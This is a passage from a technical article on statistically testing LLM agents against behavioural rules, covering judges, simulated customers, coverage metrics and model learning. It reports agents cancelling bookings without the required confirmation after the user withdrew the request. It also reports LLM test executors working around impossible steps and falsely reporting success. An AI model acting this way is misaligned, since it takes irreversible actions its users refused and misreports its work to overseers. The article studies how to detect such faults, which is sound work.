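This means each test needs stronger evidence to fail. Four violations in 100 runs have a p-value of 1.8% against a 1% ceiling on the violation rate, which is enough for a *fail* if there is only one test. If the worst result in a suite of 14 tests is four violations, no test fails. At least one test would need five violations, which have a p-value of 0.34%.

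False passes don't accumulate in the same way, because the suite passes only if every test passes. An agent that is above the ceiling on even one test therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing the suite, and testers don't need to correct the pass verdicts to keep that limit.

The correction also covers only one round of testing. A team that runs the suite after every change to a prompt risks a false failure each time. Rerunning failed tests until they pass will hide real failures along with the false ones.

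### What the bound covers

The $3/n$ bound requires test conversations drawn independently from one source, and it applies only to conversations from that source. If the tester runs one script 300 times and sees no violations, the result bounds the violation rate only for that script. To bound the rate for customers in general, the tester has to use a representative sample of customer messages.

Repeating each message a few times is less informative than it looks. Suppose the tester runs 30 scripts ten times each and sees no violations. If the wording alone determines whether the agent breaks the rule, nine of the ten runs of each script add no information. The tester then has 30 independent observations rather than 300, and the upper bound on the violation rate is 9.5% rather than 1%.

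For violations after a refusal, $n$ includes only the conversations in which the tester refused. If the tester refused in 150 of 300 conversations, the bound is 2%.

Even an accurate average violation rate can hide a serious fault. Suppose the agent always deletes the order when a customer refuses with the words "leave it for now", but handles every other refusal correctly. If that phrase makes up 0.5% of refusals, the overall violation rate is 0.5%, which is below a 1% ceiling. If the phrase rose to 4% of refusals, the violation rate would rise to 4% without any change in the agent.

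A model-based suite deliberately includes rare sequences, so it may expose a fault that a random sample of conversations would miss. But an agent's pass rate on the suite doesn't estimate how often customers will meet a fault, because the W-method selects sequences without regard to how often customers produce them. A tester can also set a separate ceiling on the failure rate in each important situation, which takes a few hundred runs per situation.

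The runs must also be independent and come from the same agent. Gerhold and Stoelinga assume in their later version of pioco that one trace distribution governs every run. Model updates can break this kind of assumption, and Bhardwaj points out that stored responses can too. Some providers return the same stored reply to identical requests, so 300 clean runs might be 300 copies of one reply. The count also depends on what the tester recognises as a violation, so a judge's errors can move the estimate in either direction.

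### What AgentAssay measures

AgentAssay is a software package for regression testing, which checks whether a new version of an agent is worse than the old one. It can run automatically before each release. A pass allows the release if coverage is high enough, a fail blocks it, and if the verdict is inconclusive, a person decides.

Comparing two versions takes more runs than checking one against a ceiling, because both versions have unknown violation rates. Bhardwaj's formula gives 389 runs of each version for a 95% chance of detecting a rise in violations from 1% to 5%. The formula overstates the chance of detection for the verdict as defined, because a *fail* requires the observed difference to be both statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest difference that matters. If the true difference is exactly that size, the observed one falls short about half the time, so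 the chance of detection is closer to 50%.

The tool scores the coverage of a test suite in five ways:

| Measure | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| Tool coverage | Share of the available tools that the agent called |
| Path coverage | Share of the estimated number of possible action sequences that occurred |
| State coverage | Number of distinct situations the agent was in, converted to a score below 1 |
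| Boundary coverage | Share of extreme argument values, such as an empty list, that the agent passed to tools |
| Model coverage | Share of the language models the agent should support that the tester tried |

Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so Bhardwaj uses ecologists' formula for estimating the number of species from a sample. If the tests produce $d$ different paths, of which $f_1$ occurred once and $f_2$ occurred twice, the estimated total is $d+f_1^2/(2f_2)$. Suppose 100 conversations with the shop's agent produce eight paths, four of them once and two of them twice. The estimated total is 12, so path coverage is 67%. If the next conversation takes a new path, the estimate rises to 15.25 and coverage falls to 59%. The fall is reasonable, since a new path after 100 conversations suggests that there are others, but it would confuse a team that required coverage to rise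 with every test.

These scores describe what the agent did without comparing it to a model of what the agent is allowed to do. Full tool coverage would show that the shop's agent had called *confirm* at least once, but not whether the customer had agreed.

Bhardwaj tested the package in 7,605 runs, which cost $227 and used five language models on e-commerce, customer support and coding tasks. He used 5,250 of the runs to measure how much agents vary. The average length ranged from 106 tokens per run for Llama 4 Maverick to 561 for Mistral Large 3, so the tasks were much shorter than those many agents carry out.

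The remaining experiments compared ways to reduce the resources a regression check needs. Wald's test needed 22 runs, 78% fewer than the 100 used by the fixed-size test. Every run passed, so the score moved by the same amount each time and the test always stopped after 22 runs. The result confirms the arithmetic for a faultless agent but doesn't show how many runs the test would save with an agent that sometimes fails.

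The abstract also reports that behavioural fingerprinting achieved "86% detection power where binary pass/fail testing has 0%". A fingerprint reduces each run to 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what it cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two groups of runs.

The pass rate was 100% throughout, so pass/fail testing had no drop to detect, and the 0% doesn't mean that it missed any broken agents. The 86% is the share of comparisons in which the fingerprint test reported a difference in behaviour, though the figure is 79% elsewhere in the paper. Bhardwaj describes experiments with deliberately worsened agents as still in preparation. Until someone compares agents with known differences, it is hard to tell how many of the reported changes were real.

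The claim of "100% cost savings" is similarly narrow. In its cheapest mode, AgentAssay analyses recorded runs and makes no new calls to a language model. This is useful for measuring coverage or finding past violations. But as Bhardwaj acknowledges, recordings of the old agent can't show how a new version behaves. A team that has just changed its agent's prompt still has to pay for new runs.

Detecting a change is also different from detecting a violation. If the shop's agent used to ask first in 90% of conversations and now looks up the order first in half of them, its fingerprint will change, but both versions conform. An agent that has always cancelled orders without asking will have a stable fingerprint despite the violation. The fingerprint counts tool calls without recording what the customer said, so a run in which the agent confirms after a *no* can look the same as one in which it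 confirms after a *yes*.

A fingerprint test could still give early warning with little effort. If the shop suspects that its provider has updated the language model without saying so, a changed fingerprint would be a good reason to run the few hundred conversations needed to check the ceiling again.

### When a mutant of a random agent counts as killed

A test suite "kills" a mutant when it detects the inserted fault. With a random agent, a single failed test is weak evidence of the fault, because the original may also fail sometimes.

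AgentAssay makes mutants by changing the agent's setup instead of its code. It has 12 kinds of change:

- In the prompt, it can replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, add irrelevant text or remove an instruction.
- It can remove a tool, reorder the list of tools or make a tool's description misleading.
- It can swap the language model for a comparable one or for an older or weaker one.
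- In the context, it can cut text off, add irrelevant passages or change the order of passages.

Under Bhardwaj's definition, a suite kills a mutant if at least one of these things happens on at least one test:

- The verdict differs from the original agent's.
- The pass rates differ by at least a chosen amount, and the difference is statistically significant.
- The outputs, or features of the runs such as their length, have a significantly different distribution.

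Suppose a tester removes the instruction "ask before you cancel" from the shop's prompt and runs the refusal test 100 times on each version. The original agent breaks the rule once and the mutant nine times. If the two had the same violation rate, the probability that ten violations would split at least this unevenly is

$$2\cdot\frac{\binom{100}{9}\binom{100}{1}+\binom{100}{10}}{\binom{200}{10}}\approx0.018$$

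This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and the 2 allows for a split in either direction. At a 5% significance level and a minimum difference of five percentage points, the suite kills the mutant.

But if the tester compares the versions on 14 tests, each at the 5% level, even a mutant that behaves exactly like the original could have a 51% chance of being "killed" by at least one. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 14, so the p-value has to be below 0.36%, and the mutant would need 12 violations against the original's one, instead of nine.

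A change of verdict is the riskiest of the three criteria, although Bhardwaj calls it the strongest. If a tester runs an agent with a true violation rate of 0.5% 300 times against a 1% ceiling, the agent passes only if there are no violations, which has a probability of 22%. If the tester then runs a second batch of 300, there is about a 35% chance that one batch passes and the other doesn't. In that case, this criterion would count the agent as killed even though nobody had changed it.

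The criterion about distributions has a different weakness. A suite can kill a mutant that follows every rule just because a synonym in the prompt makes the agent's answers slightly longer. Under a stricter definition, which is more useful for conformance testing, a suite kills a mutant only if it shows, after correction for the number of tests, that the mutant breaks the rules more often than the original.

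Computing the mutation score therefore takes many conversations. One mutant of each of the 12 kinds, with 14 tests run 100 times each, would take 16,800 conversations, plus 1,400 for the original agent. Bhardwaj suggests using fewer kinds of mutant and stopping each comparison early with Wald's test, which could cut the number of conversations by an estimated 85%. The published results of the 7,605 runs do not include a mutation score, so it is unclear how many faulty agents such a suite would catch.

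## Translating free text into test events, and errors in the tester

The model of the shop's agent has nine events, plus silence, but customers and agents exchange sentences. When testing the tool server, the adapter could encode *cancel* as one fixed message and decode the result by reading a few fields. To test the agent, the adapter also has to interpret free text, and a misinterpretation can change the verdict.

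### From events to messages and back

| Direction | Event | Concrete form | What the adapter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the agent | *request* | "Please cancel order A17." | Picks a wording from a list |
| To the agent | *no* | "Actually, leave it." | Picks a wording from a list |
| To the agent | *done* | A tool result reporting that A17 is gone | Fills in a template |
| From the agent | *confirm* | A call to `confirm_order` with `order_id` A17 | Reads the tool's name and the argument |
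| From the agent | *question* | "That's the desk lamp. Shall I cancel it?" | Interprets the text |
| From the agent | *reply* | "Order A17 is still open." | Interprets the text |

A few lines of code can reliably label a tool call because it arrives as structured data, but messages to the customer are free text. An adapter that labeled every message with a question mark as a *question* would mislabel "Order A17 is still open. Can I help with anything else?" and miss "Let me know if you'd like me to go ahead and cancel A17."

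If the agent sends that last message straight after a *request* and the adapter labels it a *reply*, a correct agent fails the test, because the model permits only *question* or *lookup* at that point. The opposite mistake can let a faulty agent pass. If the agent asks only "Can I help with anything else?" and the adapter labels this a *question*, the tester answers *yes*. The agent may then call *confirm* without having asked about the cancellation.

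Some messages fit two labels. For example, "I can't find B20. Shall I cancel A17 instead?" reports a problem and asks a question. The modeller has to decide which label takes priority, or have the adapter return *inconclusive* when the label is ambiguous.

### Labels that are too coarse or too fine

Suppose a deterministic agent always asks for confirmation when the customer gives an order number and always looks up the order when they don't. If the adapter labels both "cancel A17" and "cancel my lamp order" as *request*, the tester will record the same input leading to *question* in some runs and *lookup* in others. If 30% of the tester's requests include an order number, the agent will appear to ask for confirmation at random, with a probability of 30%.

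Under ioco this does no harm, because the model permits both outputs, but it can waste effort. A tester who believes the choice is random might send "cancel A17" 300 times, hoping to see a *lookup* that will never occur.

Coarse labels are more dangerous when they cover messages that the model should treat differently. If "yes" and "yes, unless it's already shipped" both count as *yes*, the model permits *confirm* after either one. An agent that gets the second answer and cancels an order that has already shipped will then pass.

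The modeller can split a label, but each split adds tests. If the tester treats 50 wordings each of *request*, *yes* and *no* as separate events, the model's ten transitions become 157, and a request followed by an answer can take 5,000 forms. Running each form the 299 times needed to look for a 1% violation rate would take about 1.5 million conversations.

Labeling outputs by their exact wording is even less practical, because repeated runs rarely end with identical messages. Almost every run would add a new event, and coverage would never be complete.

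Two messages can safely share a label if the model should permit the same behaviour after both. The tester should still vary and record the wording within each label, so it can later check whether an apparently random difference in behaviour depends on the wording.

### When a language model runs the test

A language model can do some of this translation, but then the tester may also behave randomly. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (Salva and Taguelmimt, 2025) studied how this affects verdicts. Language models tested ordinary websites by carrying out test cases written in English, with steps such as "Click on 'Sign in'" followed by assertions about the resulting page.

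Such a test is unsound in the usual sense, because the language model may misread a page and fail a correct website. Salva and Taguelmimt therefore define *weak unsoundness*, which allows for such wrong verdicts in rare contexts. A context covers the conditions of a run, including the language model's behaviour. A test is weakly unsound if every conforming website passes it outside a rare set of contexts, and at least one conforming website fails it in a context within that set.

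The threshold comes from Six Sigma, a method of industrial quality control. The language model must succeed at each kind of task at least 93.32% of the time, the "three sigma" level. This is low for a long test, because a model at the threshold would complete all of a ten-step test correctly only about half the time if errors at different steps were independent ($0.9332^{10}\approx0.50$).

They also estimate how consistent a test's verdicts will be. If a language model succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its consistency score for that task is

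$$s=1-2\sigma,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The score is 0 if the model succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Each navigation step gets the product of two scores, one for checking that the page is ready and one for performing the action. Each assertion gets a single score. A check gets a score of 1 if a fixed rule can decide it. The score for the whole test is the average over its steps.

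Salva and Taguelmimt measured $\sigma$ for eight language models, running each test 20 times. Their measurements give these consistency scores:

| Language model | Navigation | Assertions | Checking readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Devstral 24B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
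| Qwen 3 14B | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | couldn't navigate | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Only Llama 3.1 70B passed the three-sigma threshold on all three tasks, with average accuracies of at least 98%. For example, a test might have six navigation steps, whose readiness a fixed rule can check, and one assertion for the language model to judge. Such a test scores 0.90 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.23 with Mistral Nemo.

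The estimates differed from the observed consistency by 2% on average for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 14B, but by 30% for Mistral Nemo. Averaging over steps can also hide a serious weakness. A test with nine perfectly reliable steps and one step with a 50/50 outcome scores 0.9, even if that step decides the verdict.

Ambiguous wording caused some of the variation. Given an assertion that a term appears "4 times", some models required exactly four occurrences and others at least four. The same model could also change its interpretation between runs.

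The 2026 journal version, Salva's *Reliable Execution of Natural Language Test Cases for GUI Applications*, handles ambiguity by adding a grammar of permitted steps. A language model rewrites any step that doesn't fit the grammar, such as one that fills in several fields at once. If the rewritten step still doesn't fit, the verdict is *inconclusive*. Fixed rules now decide, without a language model, whether the page is ready for the next step.

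This version also defines *weak laxness*, where a test passes a faulty system only in contexts whose individual probabilities are below a chosen limit. Many such contexts can add up to a large share of runs, so the definition doesn't cap the overall rate of wrong verdicts.

Salva measured false failures by running 65 tests 20 times each on six working websites, and false passes by altering 45 tests so that they should fail.

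| Wrong result | Llama 70B | Qwen 3 14B | Mistral Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct website gets *fail* | 0% | 3.3% | 24% |
| Correct website gets *fail* or *inconclusive* | 0.6% | 10% | 34% |
| Altered test gets *pass* | 3.7% | 2.3% | 23.7% |

All the false passes came from altered assertions. The program first checks an assertion with a fixed rule, but if the rule rejects it, a language model can overrule the rule. The models sometimes accepted assertions with small changes to the text, such as a capital letter in place of a lower-case one. Altered navigation steps never passed, because no language model could overrule the readiness check. In a simpler version without that check, the language model often worked around an impossible step and reported success.

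The same lesson applies to the shop's tester. If code finds a *confirm* call for A17 after a refusal, no language model should be able to change the verdict from *fail* to *pass*.

### Simulated customers

Testers also use language models to play the customer, and the model may send the wrong input. Suppose the test calls for *request*, but the simulated customer writes "Cancel A17, and yes, I'm sure." This contains both *request* and *yes*, so the test no longer checks whether the agent would have asked for confirmation.

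In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran the same GPT-5.5 agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the language model playing the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64% to 80% across seven simulated customers. Each customer attempted each task once, so chance may explain part of the difference. The simulated customers' most common mistake was giving information too early.

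In 24% of the successful conversations, the customer had broken its own instructions. Early disclosure lowered the agent's success rate by only about four percentage points on average, but it also reduced the agent's tool calls by about one in successful runs. A tester who looked only at success would therefore miss that the customer had done part of the agent's work.

A language model also judged whether the customers followed their instructions, but it missed some errors. The customer skipped an action the task required in 54 telecom conversations, and 23 of these still passed every criterion the judge applied.

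How often such errors occur depends on the benchmark. Reviewers for *τ²-Bench* (2025) found simulated-customer errors in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline conversations. The errors made the task impossible to complete in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline conversations. For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), reviewers found errors this serious in only 4 of 194 conversations. An early "yes" wouldn't count as serious by this standard, because the agent can still complete the task, but it would spoil a test of the confirmation rule.

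A simulated customer that follows its instructions may still behave unlike a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative, tended to give all their information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. A low violation rate with simulated customers may therefore underestimate the rate with real ones.

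Scripting the customer's messages avoids wrong inputs. If a test needs a language model to improvise them, the adapter can label the customer's messages as well as the agent's, and return *inconclusive* if a customer message doesn't match the event the test called for.

### How well judges read agent runs

Judges often agree with people. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge matched human verdicts on 96% of 941 decisions about agent runs. In *ParaAgent* (2026), agreement ranged from 81% to 89% depending on the question. According to *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges of coding agents did well on simple checks but struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout a long log.

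High agreement can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. Elkoussy and Perez compared a judge with a formal check of whether an agent's answer was grounded in its tool results, and the two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the formal check 20.9%. Two graders accepting answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, so Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. Kappa for the judge in *SkillForgeBench* was about 0.90.

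Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges on a simulated refund desk where the correct verdicts were known in advance. He took correct runs and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A language model with 14 billion parameters judged the runs in two ways:

| Judge's view and task | Flagged faults that left the reply unchanged | Flagged correct runs |
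|---|---|---|
| Reads only the request and final reply | 34% to 76%, depending on the fault | 33 of 100 |
| Reads every step and checks each one | 200 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

The first judge hadn't detected any of these faults. It received the same text for each faulty run as for the correct run from which that run was made, so it flagged both or neither. A tester can expose this problem by also giving the judge the matching correct run for each faulty one. As in mutation testing, the inserted fault counts as detected only if the verdicts on the two runs differ.

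The judge that checked every step was still poor at checking the final reply. Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription, using four different wordings. The judge caught one wording every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. This is a serious gap for the shop, whose agent might tell a customer that an order is cancelled when it isn't. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost without measurable improvement, because the judge usually made the same mistake each time.

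Judges can also do worse on real mistakes than on inserted ones. In 60 runs by a real agent, code found 13 faulty runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only six of these, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 inserted early stops. Results can also change with the software that runs the language model. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of that software, its detection rate for one type of fault changed by 54 percentage points.

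Even when a judge notices a fault, the tester may lose the information. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a company's food-ordering agent. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart. Its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The automatic check that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use these scores, and it passed all 220 conversations. In one batch of 100, human review confirmed 23 defects that this check had missed.

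### Correcting a judge's count

Suppose the shop's agent breaks the confirmation rule in 2% of runs. The judge catches 90% of violations but also flags 5% of correct runs. In 1,000 runs, the expected results are:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Correct runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 6.7% of runs, more than three times the true violation rate, and only 27% of the flags are real.

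This judge would make the earlier statistical test unsound. That test required 299 runs without a violation to show that an agent's violation rate is below 1%. A perfect agent would receive about 15 false flags in 299 runs and would almost certainly fail.

If the tester needs only the overall rate, they can correct for the judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. If $f$ is the share of runs the judge flags, $s$ its detection rate and $a$ its false-alarm rate, the estimated violation rate is

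$$\hat q=\frac{f-a}{s-a}=\frac{0.067-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.02$$

The tester estimates $s$ and $a$ from runs that people have also judged. When violations are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate $a$ can greatly change the estimated violation rate. If $a$ were actually 4%, the same 6.7% flag rate would imply a violation rate of 3.1%, but if $a$ were 6%, it would imply only 0.8%. Estimating a false-alarm rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 runs that people have judged correct.

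With that many human verdicts, the shop may not need the judge. Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human verdicts alone, assuming the same number of human verdicts and unlimited judged runs. The shop's judge doesn't meet this condition. With 1,000 human verdicts on randomly chosen runs, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points without the judge and 0.8 with the corrected judge. At a 90% detection rate, the judge would improve on human verdicts alone only if its false-alarm rate were below about 1.4%.

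The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a new version of the agent still breaks the rule in 2% of runs, but its longer messages raise the judge's false-alarm rate to 7%. The judge now flags 8.7% of runs, and the old correction gives a violation rate of 4.3%. The shop would wrongly conclude that violations had more than doubled.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which sharing one correction between two language models made the better one look worse than the other. The variance of the corrected estimate grows as $1/(s-a)^2$, so the correction becomes less reliable when the judge can barely distinguish violations from correct runs. Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, was more stable. It starts from human verdicts on the agent being tested and uses the judge's verdicts to refine the estimate.

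No correction of this kind can help if the judge flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula then gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate.

The correction estimates a rate but doesn't show which flags are real. People would have to review the 67 flagged runs to find the 18 violations, and a random sample of the other 933 to estimate how many the judge missed.

### Judging text, tool calls or the database

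A tester can avoid many of these errors by using a judge only where code can't decide. Code can compare the final database with the expected one exactly, but this checks only the result. In *ARGUS* (2026), many conversations reached the correct final state even though the simulated customer had taken a forbidden shortcut. When one weaker language model played the customer, the final-state check's false-positive rate reached 64.7%.

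Rules about tool calls can detect a missing step, but only if someone has written the right rule. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every fault of four types and no faults of the other two types. They didn't require the agent to look up the refund policy or check its final reply. A stricter rule requiring a fixed sequence of tools caught all 50 missing policy lookups, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real agent runs that the original rules had passed.

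Code is enough for the shop's most important test, because a scripted refusal needs no interpretation. Even if the adapter misreads an earlier message and sends the refusal at an odd moment, calling `confirm_order` for A17 right after the refusal is still a violation.

The shop needs a judge to find out whether the agent told the customer something false. Code can narrow this task too, by selecting the runs in which order A17 is still open in the database. The judge then only has to decide whether the final message says the order is cancelled.

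## Mining or learning a model from the agent itself

If the shop bought its agent from a supplier and has neither the prompt nor a manual, it can still chat with the agent and keep the transcripts. Some programs can build a state machine from these transcripts. Others choose each message to send to the agent and build the state machine from its answers. Either way, the state machine describes how the agent actually behaves, but a conformance test requires a description of the behaviour that is permitted.

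### Building a graph from recorded runs

Process mining reconstructs a business process from its event logs. The simplest model it produces is the directly-follows graph, which has a node for each activity and an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever immediately follows the first in the logs.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build such graphs from recorded agent runs. Their program arranges the runs in a tree, where two runs share a branch until their events differ. It then merges all points that follow the same activity, which leaves one state per activity plus a start state. For twelve public datasets, the graphs had 7 to 43 states, and each took less than a second to build.

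Because of the merging, the graph accepts runs that nobody has recorded. It needs to do this to be useful, but it can also join parts of two correct conversations into an incorrect one. Suppose the shop has these two recordings:

- *request, question, yes, lookup, details, confirm, done, reply*
- *request, question, no, lookup, details, reply*

In the first conversation, the agent checks the order again before cancelling it, and in the second, it checks the order to tell the customer its status. Both conversations follow the confirmation rule. But the graph has a single node for *details*, with arrows to both *confirm* and *reply*, so it also contains the path *request, question, no, lookup, details, confirm*. A tester who treated the graph as a model of permitted behaviour would pass an agent that cancels an order after the customer says no.

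The graph can also omit real behaviour. As its last step, the program removes any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. If the agent called *confirm* straight after a *no* in just one recorded conversation, the graph wouldn't show it.

Cho and colleagues also calculate how many recordings are enough to see every transition. If there are $r$ transitions and each appears in at least a share $p$ of runs, the chance of missing any of them is at most $\delta$ after

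$$N\ge\frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

runs. For the ten transitions in the model of the shop's agent, with $p=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, this is 530 conversations. As with the fairness assumption, someone has to supply the minimum $p$, and rarer transitions may still be missing.

### AgentEval: from a mined graph to boundary tests

In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a directly-follows graph to decide what to test. Their tool, AgentEval, can only chat with the agent and start a new session.

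It first explores the agent, usually for 12 sessions of up to six turns. One language model plans each session and another plays the user. In the first session, the simulated user asks what the agent can do. In the next two, it completes an ordinary task, and in the fourth it repeats an earlier request to see whether the agent handles it the same way. For each remaining session, the planner reads the transcripts so far and picks something they barely cover.

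A language model then reads all the transcripts, writes a shared list of activity names, and uses it to label what the user and the agent did in each turn. "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" get the same label. A program builds the graph from these labels and notes on each arrow what the user did between the two activities it connects.

AgentEval uses the graph to find targets for boundary tests. A workflow boundary is a point where a correct agent must check something before going on, such as whether the customer really wants to cancel. AgentEval takes a few nodes at a time and has a language model write tests that disturb the conversation there, for example by saying yes before the agent has asked anything. If the node is deep in a conversation, the test first replays the route to it. AgentEval also writes functional tests, which replay tasks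 that succeeded during exploration.

Finally, a language model plays the user in each test, and a separate judge reads the transcript and returns *pass*, *fail* or *inconclusive*.

Lin and colleagues tried this on four customer-service agents from the benchmark τ³-bench, repeating everything five times. AgentEval generated at most 50 boundary tests per agent. Another language model, the auditor, had access to the agents' source code, policies and databases and checked the tests and verdicts. By its count, the tests for each agent covered between 38.8 and 46.0 distinct boundaries on average.

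The table compares AgentEval with three simpler ways of generating boundary tests. The last column is the sum of the published averages for the four agents, including only runs where a person confirmed the fault.

| Basis for the tests | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Banking | Runs with a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | 36.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 39.0 | 6.4 |
| Transcripts, with a random turn as each target | 31.2 | 31.6 | 28.0 | 36.2 | 7.8 |
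| Transcripts and a summary of the graph | 41.0 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 37.4 | 4.2 |
| AgentEval, with the graph's nodes as targets | 46.0 | 42.6 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 8.6 |

Using the nodes as targets gave the most distinct boundaries for every agent, although its lead of 0.6 over transcripts alone in Telecom is much smaller than the variation between repetitions. The last column shows less benefit from the graph, since tests aimed at random turns revealed nearly as many faults as AgentEval's despite covering the fewest boundaries. These results don't show that a more varied suite finds many more faults, though it may still be worth having.

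Some faults were serious. In one boundary test, the user asked the airline agent to cancel a business-class round trip for two and withdrew the request in the next turn. The agent cancelled the $8,872 booking at once, without asking for confirmation. The retail agent did much the same with a $360.55 order and then said the cancellation couldn't be undone.

According to the auditor, the false-alarm rate for boundary tests was between 3% and 7%, depending on the agent. The real rate is probably higher, because Lin and colleagues confirmed by hand only 43 of the 81 boundary-test runs in which the judge and the auditor both found the agent at fault. For functional tests, they confirmed 43 of 69. They had chosen the auditor because it agreed with an expert about which documented behaviours a test covers, which is a different task from recognising a fault.

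If the 38 unconfirmed boundary runs were false alarms, the average false-alarm rate would be about 9%, roughly twice the auditor's figure. By the same rough calculation, a developer who investigated a failed boundary test would find a real fault just over a third of the time.

Lin and colleagues also inserted faults of their own:

| Location of the fault | Average number detected |
|---|---|
| One of the agent's replies in a transcript | 74.3 of 89 |
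| A rule in the agent's policy | 28.0 of 32 |
| The data a tool returns or writes | 17.0 of 29 |

The evaluation used only faults designed to be visible in the conversation and relevant to an existing test, so detection rates for faults in general would probably be lower. Tool faults were hardest to detect in the retail agent, where AgentEval caught 3.4 of 8. The agent often worked out the correct value from context, or noticed the problem and passed the user to a human. This method cannot detect a fault that changes only the database, such as a wrong refund amount that the agent never mentions.

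A full round of boundary testing, including exploration, took 0.6 to 1.8 hours and about 1,100 to 2,100 language model calls per agent. Building the graph added almost nothing to these totals.

### Learning a deterministic system with L\*

AgentEval's explorer chooses its own conversations but has no rule for determining when it has reached every state. Active automata learning has such a rule, at least for deterministic systems. Its best-known algorithm is Dana Angluin's $L^*$ (1987).

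*L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) explains the two kinds of query that $L^*$ uses. In a membership query, the learner originally asked whether a string belongs to a formal language; for a Mealy machine, it sends a sequence of inputs and records the outputs. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a proposed machine is correct and receives a counterexample if it isn't.

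The algorithm is based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) summarises. Applied to Mealy machines, the idea is that two input sequences lead to the same state exactly when no continuation can tell them apart. The learner therefore keeps a table of how the system responds after different beginnings. For the shop's cancellation service, the rows that matter are:

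| Inputs so far | Response to *open* | Response to *cancel* | Response to *confirm* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ok | error | error |
| *open* | ok | ask | error |
| *open, cancel* | ok | ask | done |

The learner also extends each row by one more input. After *open, cancel, confirm*, the responses are the same as in the first row, so the learner records this *confirm* as a transition back to the initial state. No extension produces a fourth kind of row. The learner therefore proposes a three-state machine, which is the original table of N, O and P.

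Filling in the table takes the same 21 tests that cover every pair of transitions in the service. The learner uses their outputs to build a model, whereas a tester who already has one compares the outputs with it.

Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a black box with certainty, so in practice the learner runs conformance tests, using the proposed machine as the model. The W-method is one option, and its guarantee again depends on an assumed upper bound on the number of states in the black box.

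Suppose the service has the faulty retry counter that deletes an order at the fourth *cancel* in a row. The 21 tests still produce a three-state machine, but the W-method's suite for one extra state then reveals the unexpected *done*. An ordinary test would fail the service here, whereas the learner treats the mismatch as an error in its proposed machine and adds states until the model also deletes the order at the fourth *cancel*.

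Learning a deterministic system can take few queries. According to *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026), a newer algorithm called $L^\#$ needs $O(kn^2+n\log m)$ queries, where $k$ is the number of inputs, $n$ is the number of states, and $m$ is the length of the longest counterexample. For a tool server with 20 inputs and three states, $kn^2$ is only 180.

But $L^*$ fills each cell of its table with a single answer and relies on that answer being the same every time. Suppose the shop's agent responds to *request* with *question* 70% of the time and *lookup* 30%. Two rows that belong to the same state will then have different entries for *request* with a probability of 42%, and that difference would make the learner create a state that doesn't exist.

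### Learning probabilities by sampling

Tappler and colleagues adapt $L^*$ to Markov decision processes, state machines in which each input leads to one of several outputs and next states with fixed probabilities. In their example, a faulty coffee machine that receives a coin and a button press produces coffee 80% of the time and otherwise resets itself.

Each cell of the table now holds counts instead of one answer. The learner treats two cells as different if one contains an output that the other lacks, or if the share of some output differs by more than

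$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_2}}\right)\sqrt{\frac12\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}}$$

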